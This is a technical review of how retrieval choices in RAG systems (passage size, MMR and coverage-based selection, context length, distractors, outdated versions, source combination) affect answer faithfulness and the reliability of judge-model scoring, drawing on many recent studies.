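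In a harder test, search models chose between two texts. One had the answer between eight unrelated sentences, and the other was short and repeated the name from the question but didn't contain the answer. The best of the eight models chose the text with the answer only 8% of the time. The unrelated sentences came from a different article, which makes this test harsher than a normal search. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the text with the answer, so the padding was a much bigger problem for the search than for GPT-4o.

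### Searching short passages and reading long ones

A system can search short passages, then give the model the longer section around each match. In *HiChunk*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this with a fixed budget of 4,096 tokens.

Their system first divides a document into sections and then into pieces of about 200 tokens. It adds pieces to the context in order of relevance. When at least two pieces come from the same section, it replaces them with the whole section if the section fits in the remaining budget and the pieces already cover enough of it:

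$$\text{required length of the pieces}=\frac{\text{section length}}{3}\left(1+\frac{\text{tokens used}}{B}\right)$$

When the context is otherwise empty, a 900-token section needs about 330 tokens of retrieved pieces to appear in full, so two pieces totaling 400 tokens are enough. After the system has used 3,000 tokens, the section needs about 520, so it takes three pieces. Highly ranked sections are thus more likely to appear in full.

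The table shows fact coverage, the percentage of facts in the reference answer that the model's answer includes. The questions require evidence that makes up a substantial part of one or more sections, about 20 sentences on average.

| Model | One section: separate pieces | One section: merged | Several sections: separate pieces | Several sections: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9 | 55.6 | 49.1 | 53.7 |
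| Qwen3-8B | 47.4 | 50.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 66.4 |

Merging improved coverage by about three to six points without increasing the amount of text. On questions about novels, where the evidence averages fewer than two sentences, merging made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B's score for word overlap with the reference answer rose from 44.8 to 44.9.

The test favors merging, because a language model wrote the questions from whole sections and the researchers kept only those whose evidence was spread through the text. The contrast is still useful. "Who heads Orrin Freight?" needs one or two sentences, and a whole section would add little beyond a date, while "How has Orrin Freight's strategy changed under Duarte?" might need most of a section.

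The advantage of full web pages over search snippets on DailyQA fits this pattern, but the pages also contained far more text.

In *Cartridges at Scale*, a paper mainly about compressing documents, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) also tested Qwen3-8B with ordinary passages and with complete documents. The amounts of text were roughly similar. On LongHealth, which asks about the records of 20 fictional patients, including the order of events, the model answered 75.4% of the questions correctly with ten passages (about 9,900 tokens in all) and 87.4% with the right patient's entire record (11,700 tokens on average). On QuALITY, which asks about stories and articles, accuracy was 73.9% with five passages (about 4,800 tokens) and 82.5% with the whole text (5,700 tokens on average).

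A complete document was much better in both tests, but the researchers chose the right one in advance. The main risk of giving the model only one long document is that a real search can pick the wrong one, which may leave the model with nothing useful.

### Ten passages may come from four documents

More passages don't necessarily come from more documents. Hardalov and colleagues retrieved passages of up to 1,024 tokens and counted how many documents they came from.

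| Question set | Average document length | Documents among the top 3 passages | Documents among the top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 11,700 tokens | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| QuALITY | 5,713 tokens | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| TechQA | 1,509 tokens | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| FinQA (company earnings reports) | 1,026 tokens | 3.0 | 8.7 |

When documents are long, several passages often come from the same document. Whether this is a problem depends on the question. Each LongHealth question concerns one patient, so when ten passages cover an average of 4.4 records, an average of at least three of those records belong to other patients. Drawing passages from more records would make this worse. For a question about a changing fact, several passages from one old article are a bigger problem, because they leave less room for a newer source.

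Even the number of documents can overstate the number of independent sources. If eight news sites rewrite Orrin Freight's press release, the search may return eight documents, but they all rely on the company's account. A mistake in the press release would probably appear in all eight.

Ru and colleagues found little benefit from increasing the overlap between neighboring passages. The search returned more relevant passages (context precision rose from 69.3% to 71.1%) but little more information (claim recall rose from 77.8% to 78.1%).

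### Choosing passages that add something new

A search that ranks passages only by relevance can fill the context with near-copies. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998, chooses passages one at a time and penalizes those that resemble a passage it has already chosen:

$$\text{next passage}=\arg\max_{i}\left[\lambda\,\text{rel}(i)-(1-\lambda)\max_{j\in S}\text{sim}(i,j)\right]$$

Here rel(i) is the relevance of candidate i to the question, sim(i, j) is the similarity of passages i and j, and S is the set of passages chosen so far. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and at λ = 1 MMR ranks passages by relevance alone.

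Suppose the system has chosen Orrin Freight's press release first and λ is 0.7. With these invented values, the other candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the press release | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story that copies the press release | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Trade article from 2023, which names Holm | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Staff profile from 2024 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

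Ranking by relevance would put the copy second, which wastes space but does no other harm. MMR chooses the outdated trade article instead. If the staff profile's similarity to that article is also 0.40, MMR chooses the profile third. This adds the year Duarte joined, which is missing from the three most relevant passages.

The example shows both the benefit of MMR and its danger for time-sensitive questions. An outdated passage can look like a useful addition because it disagrees with the current one. The formula doesn't account for dates, so a system would have to remove superseded passages before applying it.

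Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity Enhances an LLM's Performance in RAG and Long-Context Task*, found that MMR helped. In one test, they selected sentences that made up a tenth of each document from Natural Questions. MMR raised the share of selections that contained the answer from 58.6% to 63.2%, and the share of GPT-4's replies that contained it from 51.7% to 57.3%.

The replies benefited less when the search covered many documents at once. The table shows results with up to 120,000 tokens of text, ordered by relevance score or by MMR.

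| Question set | Answer in the text: relevance | Answer in the text: MMR | Answer in the reply: relevance | Answer in the reply: MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70.7% | 71.5% | 55.2% | 56.4% |
| NarrativeQA | 13.4% | 22.6% | 10.7% | 12.8% |
| TriviaQA | 84.6% | 89.0% | 73.8% | 74.9% |

On NarrativeQA, MMR raised the share of contexts containing the answer by nine points, but the share of replies containing it by only two. GPT-4 evidently failed to use much of the new evidence. The researchers also tuned the MMR settings to each set of questions, so a system with one fixed setting may gain less. In the Natural Questions test on single documents, the best setting compared each candidate only with the sentence chosen just before it, which favors variety much less strongly than the formula above.

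Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, tested MMR against a method that scores the whole set of passages together. This coverage-based method looks for the set S with the highest value of

$$F(S)=\text{Rel}(S)+0.5\,\text{QueryCov}(S)+0.4\,\text{Repr}(S)+0.3\,\text{Div}(S)$$

subject to the token budget. Rel is the total relevance of the passages. QueryCov measures how many of the question's distinct content words they contain. Repr measures how well they represent all the candidates, with a cap that stops near-copies from earning more and more credit. Div rewards a set that draws on different documents:

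$$\text{Div}(S)=\sum_d\sqrt{r_d(S)}$$

where r_d(S) is the total relevance of the chosen passages from document d. Before scaling, two passages with a relevance of 1 contribute √2 ≈ 1.41 if they come from the same document and 1 + 1 = 2 if they come from different ones. A second passage from the same document still counts, but for less.

The method repeatedly adds the passage that raises F most per token. It chooses a 100-token passage that raises F by 0.10 (0.0010 per token) before a 500-token passage that raises it by 0.30 (0.0006 per token). It therefore favors short passages unless a long one adds more per token.

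Bala tested each method on 500 multi-step questions from HotpotQA, with the same candidates and a budget of only 160 tokens. Qwen2.5-3B wrote the answers, and F1 again measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Compression of the candidates by deleting words | 0.326 |
| Most relevant first | 0.400 |
| MMR | 0.410 |
| Hand-tuned rule | 0.429 |
| Coverage-based selection | 0.451 |

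Coverage-based selection beat ranking by relevance by 0.051. Bala writes that generic redundancy reduction hurts, but the comparison is with the hand-tuned rule, which prefers passages from different documents and with new words from the question. MMR scored 0.010 higher than ranking by relevance, so the study doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who also found a benefit from MMR. In Bala's test, though, the benefit was small and another method did better.

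On HotpotQA, coverage-based selection also beat ranking by relevance for two other small models and for Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. On three other sets of questions, the difference was not significant. One of them was MuSiQue, where the search found all the evidence for only 18% of questions, and no selection method can choose evidence that the search missed. In 14 comparisons with the hand-tuned rule, coverage-based selection did better in one, worse in one, and tied in the other 12.

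The most important factor was whether the selected text contained the answer, and including more sources helped only when they added it. Even when the search had found all the evidence for a HotpotQA question, the 160 tokens finally selected lacked the answer's exact wording 27% of the time. F1 was 0.61 with that wording and 0.20 without it. On another set of questions, coverage-based selection included more of the documents with evidence than the hand-tuned rule did, but it did not include the answer more often or improve F1.

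A budget of 160 tokens forces much harder choices than the 2,000 tokens in the Orrin Freight example, so the selection method may matter less at ordinary lengths. Neither Bala nor Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness.

### Does repeated evidence make a model more likely to follow it?

MMR treats a reworded copy as wasted space, but copies may affect how strongly a model relies on the evidence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, tested this with six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. They first recorded each model's answer from memory, then gave it invented evidence for a different answer. For instance, a model that had answered that a season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 23 episodes might be given evidence that the season had 15. The model then had to choose between its original answer, the new one and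 "uncertain".

Seeing the evidence reworded several times made the models much more likely to accept it, and this worked better than repeating the same sentence or adding details to it. If this holds for ordinary searches, many short passages that state a fact in different words could influence a model more than one long passage that states it once.

The strength of the model's memory also mattered. To measure it, Li and colleagues asked each question in seven different wordings and grouped the answers that agreed:

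$$\text{memory strength}=\sum_{c}\frac{N_c}{7}\ln\frac{N_c}{7}$$

where N_c is the number of answers in group c. Seven matching answers give 0, the highest possible score, and a split of four to three gives −0.68. The stronger the memory, the more often a model kept its original answer. GPT-4 did so for almost half of the questions from Natural Questions.

For Orrin Freight, several reworded reports of Duarte's appointment might therefore help a model that would otherwise still name Holm as chief executive. MMR would tend to remove those reports. A compromise would be to keep two or three of them and use the rest of the budget for other facts, but these experiments don't show how many are enough.

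Repetition can also reinforce the wrong answer. The web may contain dozens of articles that name Holm and only a few that name Duarte, so a search could easily return five differently worded old articles and one current press release. Li and colleagues tested the evidence against the model's memory, not against other passages, so their results don't show whether the five old articles would outweigh the new one. The risk is still a good reason to check passages' dates before treating their agreement as confirmation.

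## Why can faithfulness fall when the context doubles?

In experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Li and Iwata, faithfulness eventually fell as small models received more passages. This is surprising, because adding passages can't remove support for a claim.

Suppose a search returns ten passages, and the model answers once from the top five and once from all ten. Let C₅ and C₁₀ be the two contexts, A₅ and A₁₀ the two answers, and F(A, C) the share of A's claims that some passage in C supports. The change in faithfulness is then

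$$F(A_{10},C_{10})-F(A_5,C_5)=\big[F(A_5,C_{10})-F(A_5,C_5)\big]+\big[F(A_{10},C_{10})-F(A_5,C_{10})\big]$$

The first bracket measures the effect of adding passages while the answer stays the same, so it can't be negative. The second measures the effect of changing the answer, with the ten passages held fixed. A support-based score can therefore fall only if the model writes a different answer with weaker support, or if the scorer makes a mistake.

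This argument depends on the larger context containing everything in the smaller one. If a system shortens each passage to make room for more, it may cut the sentence that supported a claim. The argument also depends on the scorer checking every passage. If a judge model receives only part of the context, it may mark a supported claim as unsupported.

A contradiction-based score can fall even if the answer stays the same. Suppose an answer makes eight claims about Orrin Freight, including that Ines Duarte heads the company and that it employs 4,500 people. None of the first five passages contradicts any of the claims, so the score is 100%. The next five include the 2023 article, which names Peter Holm as head and gives the number of employees as 3,000. The article contradicts two of the eight claims, so the score drops to 75%, although the answer is still correct.

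### More supported claims, lower score

In practice, the answer usually changes. Suppose the model writes a longer one when it has ten passages.

| | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 8 | 14 |
| Supported claims | 7 | 11 |
| Unsupported claims | 1 | 3 |
| Faithfulness | 0.875 | 0.786 |

The longer answer contains four more supported claims but scores lower, because only four of its six new claims have support. Even five would not have kept the score at 0.875. The longer answer may be better for a user who wants a full account but worse for one who can't check it, because it contains three unsupported claims instead of one.

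Some studies use an all-or-nothing score, in which one unsupported claim makes the whole answer unfaithful. If each claim has support with probability q, independently of the others, an answer with n claims passes with probability

$$P(\text{faithful})=q^n$$

If each claim is supported with probability q = 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that every claim in an answer is supported is 66% for eight claims and 49% for 14. An all-or-nothing score can therefore fall sharply just because answers get longer, even if the share of supported claims stays the same.

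A larger k can also lower the share of retrieved passages that are relevant. If three of the first five passages are relevant but only one of the next five is, the share falls from 3/5 (60%) to 4/10 (40%).

Faithfulness falls only if the extra text leads the model to make claims that no passage supports. Diluting the context with irrelevant passages doesn't lower faithfulness by itself, because the model may ignore them, and any claim it copies from them has support. This is a problem for most of the proposed explanations, because the experiments behind them usually measured whether answers were correct, not whether the passages supported them.

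### Distractors that suggest a wrong answer

In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly an irrelevant passage pushes a model to answer. They gave the model a question and one such passage, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer.

$$\text{distracting effect}=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE})$$

They called a passage a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8 and a weak one if it scored below 0.2. Then they tested seven models on questions from Natural Questions, with the right passage always in the prompt. Adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points, while a weak one lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard distractor. Levy and colleagues similarly found that related distractors hurt most models but random ones did not.

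One example shows how a distractor can also make an answer unfaithful. The question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. According to the distractor, many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, which neither passage supports.

Amiraz and colleagues had Claude write four types of distractor. On average, passages that gave a wrong answer but said it was uncertain were the most distracting, and passages that only discussed a related topic were the least. In the Orrin Freight case, a report that Holm might return as chief executive could therefore distract the model more than the notice about the warehouse in Gdańsk. If the model turned "might return" into "has returned", its answer would be unfaithful.

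The experiment shows that distractors lower accuracy, but not how often they lower faithfulness, because the researchers checked only whether the reply contained the reference answer. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down, so each of passages six to ten should do less harm than an irrelevant passage among the first five.

### Old and new versions in the same context

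A larger k often brings in a second version of the same fact. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so an embedding search can't identify the current one. If one version is among the first five results, the other may well be among the next five.

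The earlier experiments with outdated passages showed that conflicting versions of a text make answers less correct. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) tests the role of the dates by keeping two such versions fixed and changing only the date assigned to each. As its title indicates, this redirects the answers.

Repeating the old version is still faithful, but faithfulness falls when the model mixes the versions. For example, it might combine the 2023 article about Holm with the press release about Duarte and write that Duarte replaced Holm in 2023, a date that no passage supports.

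*MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test with changing company records, includes a mix-up of this kind. A revised memo corrected the number of interviews from 43 to 34 and added a new row with the value 23, while another record still had 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34, a number that was in the records but that they did not support as the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model in the test, so the problem isn't limited to small models. One example can't show how common it is, though.

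Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) found in *When More Documents Hurt RAG* that document dates may affect faithfulness. They worked with 1,128 documents from the Wyoming Department of Transportation, including several editions of the same manuals. Adding a reranker to an ordinary search raised faithfulness on five public collections but lowered it by 0.065 on the Wyoming documents. They attribute the drop to the reranker favoring passages on the right topic but from the wrong year or edition.

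That explanation is incomplete. If the model had only copied from the wrong edition, the retrieved passages would still have supported its claims. The model must also have added something that wasn't in the passages, such as the year in the question, or the judge model must have made mistakes. The researchers didn't test which of these happened.

### Evidence in the middle

Another explanation is that models overlook evidence in the middle of a long context. Liu and colleagues popularized this idea in 2023 with *Lost in the Middle*. According to *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025), they found that models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were much worse at retrieving facts from the middle as the input approached the maximum length.

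Doubling k could matter because it changes a passage's position in the context. If the system lists passages in order of relevance and puts the question last, the fifth passage moves from right before the question at k = 5 to the middle of the list at k = 10.

Newer results are mixed. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports no such effect when Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find a single fact, but *Attention Basin* (2025) reports that models give more attention to the start and end of a block of passages, and proposes moving the most important passages there. Both could be right, since finding one clearly stated fact is easier than combining several. The best position also differs between models, as the earlier tests with one old and one new passage showed.

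Even where the effect exists, its link to faithfulness is conjecture. A model that overlooks a passage may leave its content out of the answer, which makes the answer less complete but not less faithful. Faithfulness falls only if the model fills the gap from memory or invents something.

### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer inputs hurt performance even when the model can find all the evidence. They inserted thousands of tokens of filler between the facts and the question in short problems. In a separate test, they asked the models to repeat the facts and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Across the experiments,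 performance fell by 13.9% to 85%.

The filler in that test was essays, which could have distracted the models. Du and colleagues therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces, and performance still fell. It also fell, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B, when they put the spaces first and the facts right before the question. Distracting text or a bad position can't easily explain that result.

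The strictest version of the experiment masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The model then had the same usable text as in the short problem, but the facts were farther from the question. The table shows accuracy by the number of masked tokens.

| Model and task | None | 3,750 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 86.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% |
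| Llama: school math | 86.1% | 84.4% | 82.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama: multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 51.5% | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Llama: programming | 57.3% | 51.8% | 35.3% | 7.3% |
| Mistral: adding three of 50 listed numbers | 66.0% | 61.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Mistral: school math | 64.5% | 62.4% | 59.7% | 49.4% |
| Mistral: multiple-choice questions | 53.8% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
| Mistral: programming | 34.8% | 27.5% | 26.3% | 26.9% |

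Doubling the filler from 3,750 to 7,500 tokens lowered accuracy in all eight rows, by 1.2 to 24 points. Many RAG contexts are about this long. Du and colleagues think training biases the models toward certain positions in the input, which then affects problems with unusual distances.

Larger models were mostly more robust. With up to 30,000 blank spaces added, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 did better on school math with the spaces than without them. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions but no more than 6 on the other tasks. GPT-4o also answered two sets of questions about documents. On one set, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 87.2% when the context grew from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and was 88.2% at 128,000 tokens. On the other, it barely changed between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens (71.2% to 71.4%) but was 63.2% at 128,000.

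These experiments show that length alone can make a model worse at using evidence. However, they measure task success, not faithfulness, and a wrong program or multiple-choice answer is not necessarily an unsupported claim about a passage. One example does suggest a connection between task failure and unfaithfulness. The problem included x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 blank spaces. The model correctly noted that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2. The second statement contradicts the context, so it is unfaithful as well as wrong.

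### Do longer contexts lead to more invented answers?

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured something closer to faithfulness. A program generated documents from a database, and some questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. Any specific answer to such a question was made up, so scoring didn't require a judge model.

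Roig reports the lowest rate of invented answers each model reached at any temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, this rate rose for 19 of 26 open-weight models. From 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, it rose for nine of 11. The size of the change varied widely.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
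| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |

This is good evidence that many models make more unsupported claims when they receive much more text. But the longer contexts also contained more documents, so the results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of distraction. Even the shortest context was about six times as long as ten passages of 512 tokens, so it is hard to apply the results to an increase from five passages to ten.

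Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested mostly newer models on an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, in contexts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models invented no answers in 5,760 replies to questions about missing facts. They also answered nearly every question about a stated fact correctly in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens.

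Instead, the models refused to answer more often as the context grew. On questions with a false premise, which they should have corrected, Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 70.4% at 64,000 and 89.6% at 128,000. Sonnet 5's rose unevenly from 15.4% at 2,000 tokens to 78.8% at 512,000. Eliav acknowledges that the absence of invented answers may partly reflect this tendency to refuse, since refusing was always the right response to a question about a missing fact.

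Newer models may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but the documents and instructions also differed. RAGAS can count a statement such as "I don't know" as an unsupported claim, so a model that refuses to answer more often in a long context could also appear less faithful without inventing anything.

### Claims that join several passages

When a model combines passages, it often adds a connection between them, and that connection needs support too. Suppose one passage says that Duarte took over Orrin Freight in March 2026, an article says the company had 3,000 employees in 2023, and a November report says it had 4,500. A model might write that Duarte's appointment led the company to hire 1,500 people. The passages support the date and both figures, but none says that the appointment caused the hiring, and much of the hiring may have happened before March.

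A context with k passages contains this many pairs of passages:

$$\text{pairs}=\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

Doubling the number of passages from five to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. A model won't connect most of these pairs, but the opportunities for unsupported connections grow much faster than the number of passages.

Roig's results show that combining information from several documents is especially hard in long contexts. As the context grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about a single document, and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that required counting, adding or comparing across documents.

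Subedi and colleagues suspect that combining sources also explains a large drop in faithfulness in their experiments. The "more documents" in their title refers to a larger collection, not more passages in the context. They kept k at 10 while expanding the Wyoming collection from 54 to 1,128 documents, always including the documents that contained the answers. The share of retrieved passages that came from those answer documents fell from 75.9% to 28.1%. Dilution can therefore happen even when the context stays the same size.

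They used document categories, such as design manuals and crash reports, to improve the search. One method, soft scoping, searches both the most likely categories and the whole collection, then merges the results. Another, called orchestration, lets the model choose which categories to search for up to five rounds before it answers. The table compares faithfulness when every system had the same basic answer instructions.

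| Collection | Ordinary search | Soft scoping | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming documents | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Composite-9 (nine public sources) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| MultiHop-RAG (questions that need several documents) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

On the Wyoming documents, better-targeted search did not reduce faithfulness by itself, since soft scoping scored slightly higher than ordinary search. The drop from 0.49 to 0.33 came with orchestration. In an earlier test of orchestration with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, faithfulness also fell, from 0.61 to 0.35, even though the share of the top ten passages from the right category rose from 77% to 86%. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, orchestration did not lower faithfulness.

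Subedi and colleagues tested several possible causes.

| Suspected cause | Change | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the wrong category | Better choice of category | 0.369, close to ordinary search (0.347) |
| Poor ranking | Reranker | Up on some collections, down on others |
| Type of search | Different search model | No consistent effect |
| Database software | Different index | Changes of at most 0.094 |
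| Evidence spread over several rounds | All evidence in one prompt | 0.591 to 0.600 |
| Format of the answer | Same format as ordinary search | 0.391 to 0.279 |
| Repeated evidence | Near-copies removed | 0.279 to 0.254 |

They conclude that the remaining evidence suggests faithfulness falls because the model tries to combine sources. The strongest support comes from the test that put all the evidence in one prompt. It used Composite-9, where orchestration had clearly lowered faithfulness, and the score stayed far below the 0.77 of ordinary search, so the number of rounds was not the main problem there.

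Several other tests are less convincing. The reranking experiments did not include the orchestrated system. The test of answer format appears to have started from a setup in which orchestration scored 0.391 and ordinary search 0.347. Orchestration had not lowered faithfulness in that setup, so the test can't show why it did elsewhere. The explanation is reasonable but still conjecture. Nobody counted how many unsupported claims joined two sources, which would test it more directly.

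Part of the drop may also come from the scoring. The judge model used an all-or-nothing rule and received only the first 15 passages, each cut to 800 characters. Orchestration can collect more passages than that, so some claims may have had support that the judge never received. A human rater who didn't know which system had written each answer also found orchestration less faithful. The average gap was 0.17, compared with 0.56 for the judge model, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

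*A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that adds many linked passages to the context. The system searched either 1,132 invented requirements for aerospace software, with links to show which depend on others, or a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. It started with eight search results, followed the links for up to two steps, and gave GPT-5.4 up to 15 passages, of which only 12% to 23% were relevant.

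GPT-5.4 ignored much of the irrelevant material when it chose its citations. It cited three to five passages per answer, and 48% to 65% of its citations were relevant. In one test on Wikipedia, adding links to distractors cut the relevant share of the context from 23% to 14%, but the F1 score for citations fell by only 2 to 9 points.

Faithfulness followed a different pattern in each collection. The table shows the share of answers that two judge models rated faithful, grouped by the number of links between the pieces of evidence.

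| Distance | Requirements: GPT-5.4 | Requirements: GPT-4.1 | Wikipedia: GPT-5.4 | Wikipedia: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 78% | 42% | 94% |
| Medium | 64% | 82% | 54% | 88% |
| Long | 40% | 33% | 58% | 80% |

On the aerospace requirements, faithfulness was much lower when the evidence was far apart. On Wikipedia, it rose according to one judge and fell moderately according to the other. The two judges agreed on the Wikipedia answers about as often as expected by chance, so small differences mean little. The comparison varies the distance between pieces of evidence, not the size of the context, so it doesn't show what happens when the context doubles.

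Akarsu and colleagues suggest that links between requirements often lead to passages that contradict the question, while links between Wikipedia paragraphs stay on topic. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, collections of changing facts may resemble the aerospace requirements more than the Wikipedia paragraphs, because a larger context often adds older versions of a fact that contradict the current one.

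## How far can automatic faithfulness scores be trusted?

Akarsu and colleagues' two judge models agreed only at chance level on Wikipedia answers. This is a reason for caution, because most published faithfulness scores come from a single judge. The scores for two values of k often differ by only two to four percentage points, and errors in the scores can easily be that large.

### Splitting, checking and averaging

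A judge model scores faithfulness by splitting the answer into claims, checking each one against the passages, and averaging the verdicts. It can make mistakes in both the splitting and the checking.

Splitting an answer into claims is probably the more reliable step. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one misstated the response, and 13 couldn't be understood without the surrounding text. Compound claims that the model fails to split are a worse problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that such claims often passed on evidence that supported only part of them. If "Duarte, a trained engineer, became chief executive in March 2026" is not split, a checker may accept the invented engineering degree because Orrin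 Freight's press release supports the rest of the claim.

Judges make more mistakes when they check the claims. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a human annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful or not. Qwen3-32B's labels differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the data set, and Llama 3.1 8B's differed on up to 29%.

Some of these disagreements may be human errors. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 systems. Their labels matched 56% of the time when the humans worked from scratch, and most disagreements were about partial support. Another person reviewed the disputed cases and agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessors.

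A longer context can cause errors in both directions. The judge may overlook the one passage that supports a claim, which lowers the score, or mistake a similar passage for support, which raises it. The scoring method in the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) compares each claim with every passage separately and keeps the best result. If each comparison wrongly finds support with probability f, independently of the others, then

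$$P(\text{unsupported claim passes})=1-(1-f)^k$$

With f = 1%, an unsupported claim passes 5% of the time with five passages and 10% of the time with ten.

A longer answer gives the judge more claims to check. If its error rate per claim stays the same, the expected average score across claims doesn't change, but an all-or-nothing score falls sharply. A judge that wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims would pass a perfectly faithful answer with eight claims 43% of the time, and one with 14 claims 23% of the time.

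Judges also become less accurate on long answers in some tasks. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that accuracy fell on three data sets but not on others. Because of cost limits, the LiveRAG organizers scored only the first 300 words of each answer, so unsupported claims after that point had no effect on the score.

### Better search, same faithfulness

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) examines how changes to a RAG system affect its scores. The researchers built LASAGNA, an open-source framework for changing one stage of the system without changing the others. They tested 450 configurations on collections of 5,000 to 200,000 documents.

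The main experiment varied eight stages, including the embedding model, passage splitting, reranking and a final check of the evidence or answer. These stages could be combined in 30,720 ways, so the researchers chose a small set from which they could still estimate the effect of each stage. They measured search quality for 167 configurations and faithfulness for 122. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers and judged them with RAGAS.

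Search quality and faithfulness were almost uncorrelated (−0.01) across the 113 configurations with both scores. The two scores depended on different stages. The embedding model accounted for about 16% of the variation in search quality but less than 2% of the variation in faithfulness. Rewriting or expanding the question before the search accounted for 22% of the variation in faithfulness, and the final check accounted for another 22%. Configurations that rewrote the question by splitting it into parts had an average faithfulness of 0.645, compared with 0.778 for those with no rewriting.

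A change that improves the search doesn't necessarily improve faithfulness, because a model can faithfully repeat an irrelevant passage. But the correlation of −0.01 between search quality and faithfulness probably understates the connection. The researchers measured search quality on 93 questions and faithfulness on a separate set of 56, and random error in either score pulls a correlation toward zero.

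### What answer length does to the score

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen also tested whether short answers score better just because they are short. For 50 questions, they kept the passages and the model the same but told the model to answer in one short sentence (concise), from the context (neutral), or in detail with supporting facts (verbose).

| Instruction | Average length | Faithfulness | Faithfulness after length correction |
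|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 tokens | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 tokens | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Verbose | 249 tokens | 0.644 | 0.824 |

In a regression that controlled for the instruction and the question set, each extra 100 tokens was associated with a score 0.126 points lower on the 0-to-1 scale. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.19 points.

For the last column, the researchers fitted a line that predicts faithfulness from the logarithm of answer length. They then removed the predicted effect of length:

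$$F_{\text{adjusted}}=F-b\,(\ln T-\overline{\ln T})$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, the bar marks the average over all 150 answers, and b is the slope of the line. Since b is negative, the correction raises the scores of answers that are longer than average and lowers the scores of shorter ones. Concise answers scored 0.179 higher than verbose ones before the correction and 0.110 lower after it.

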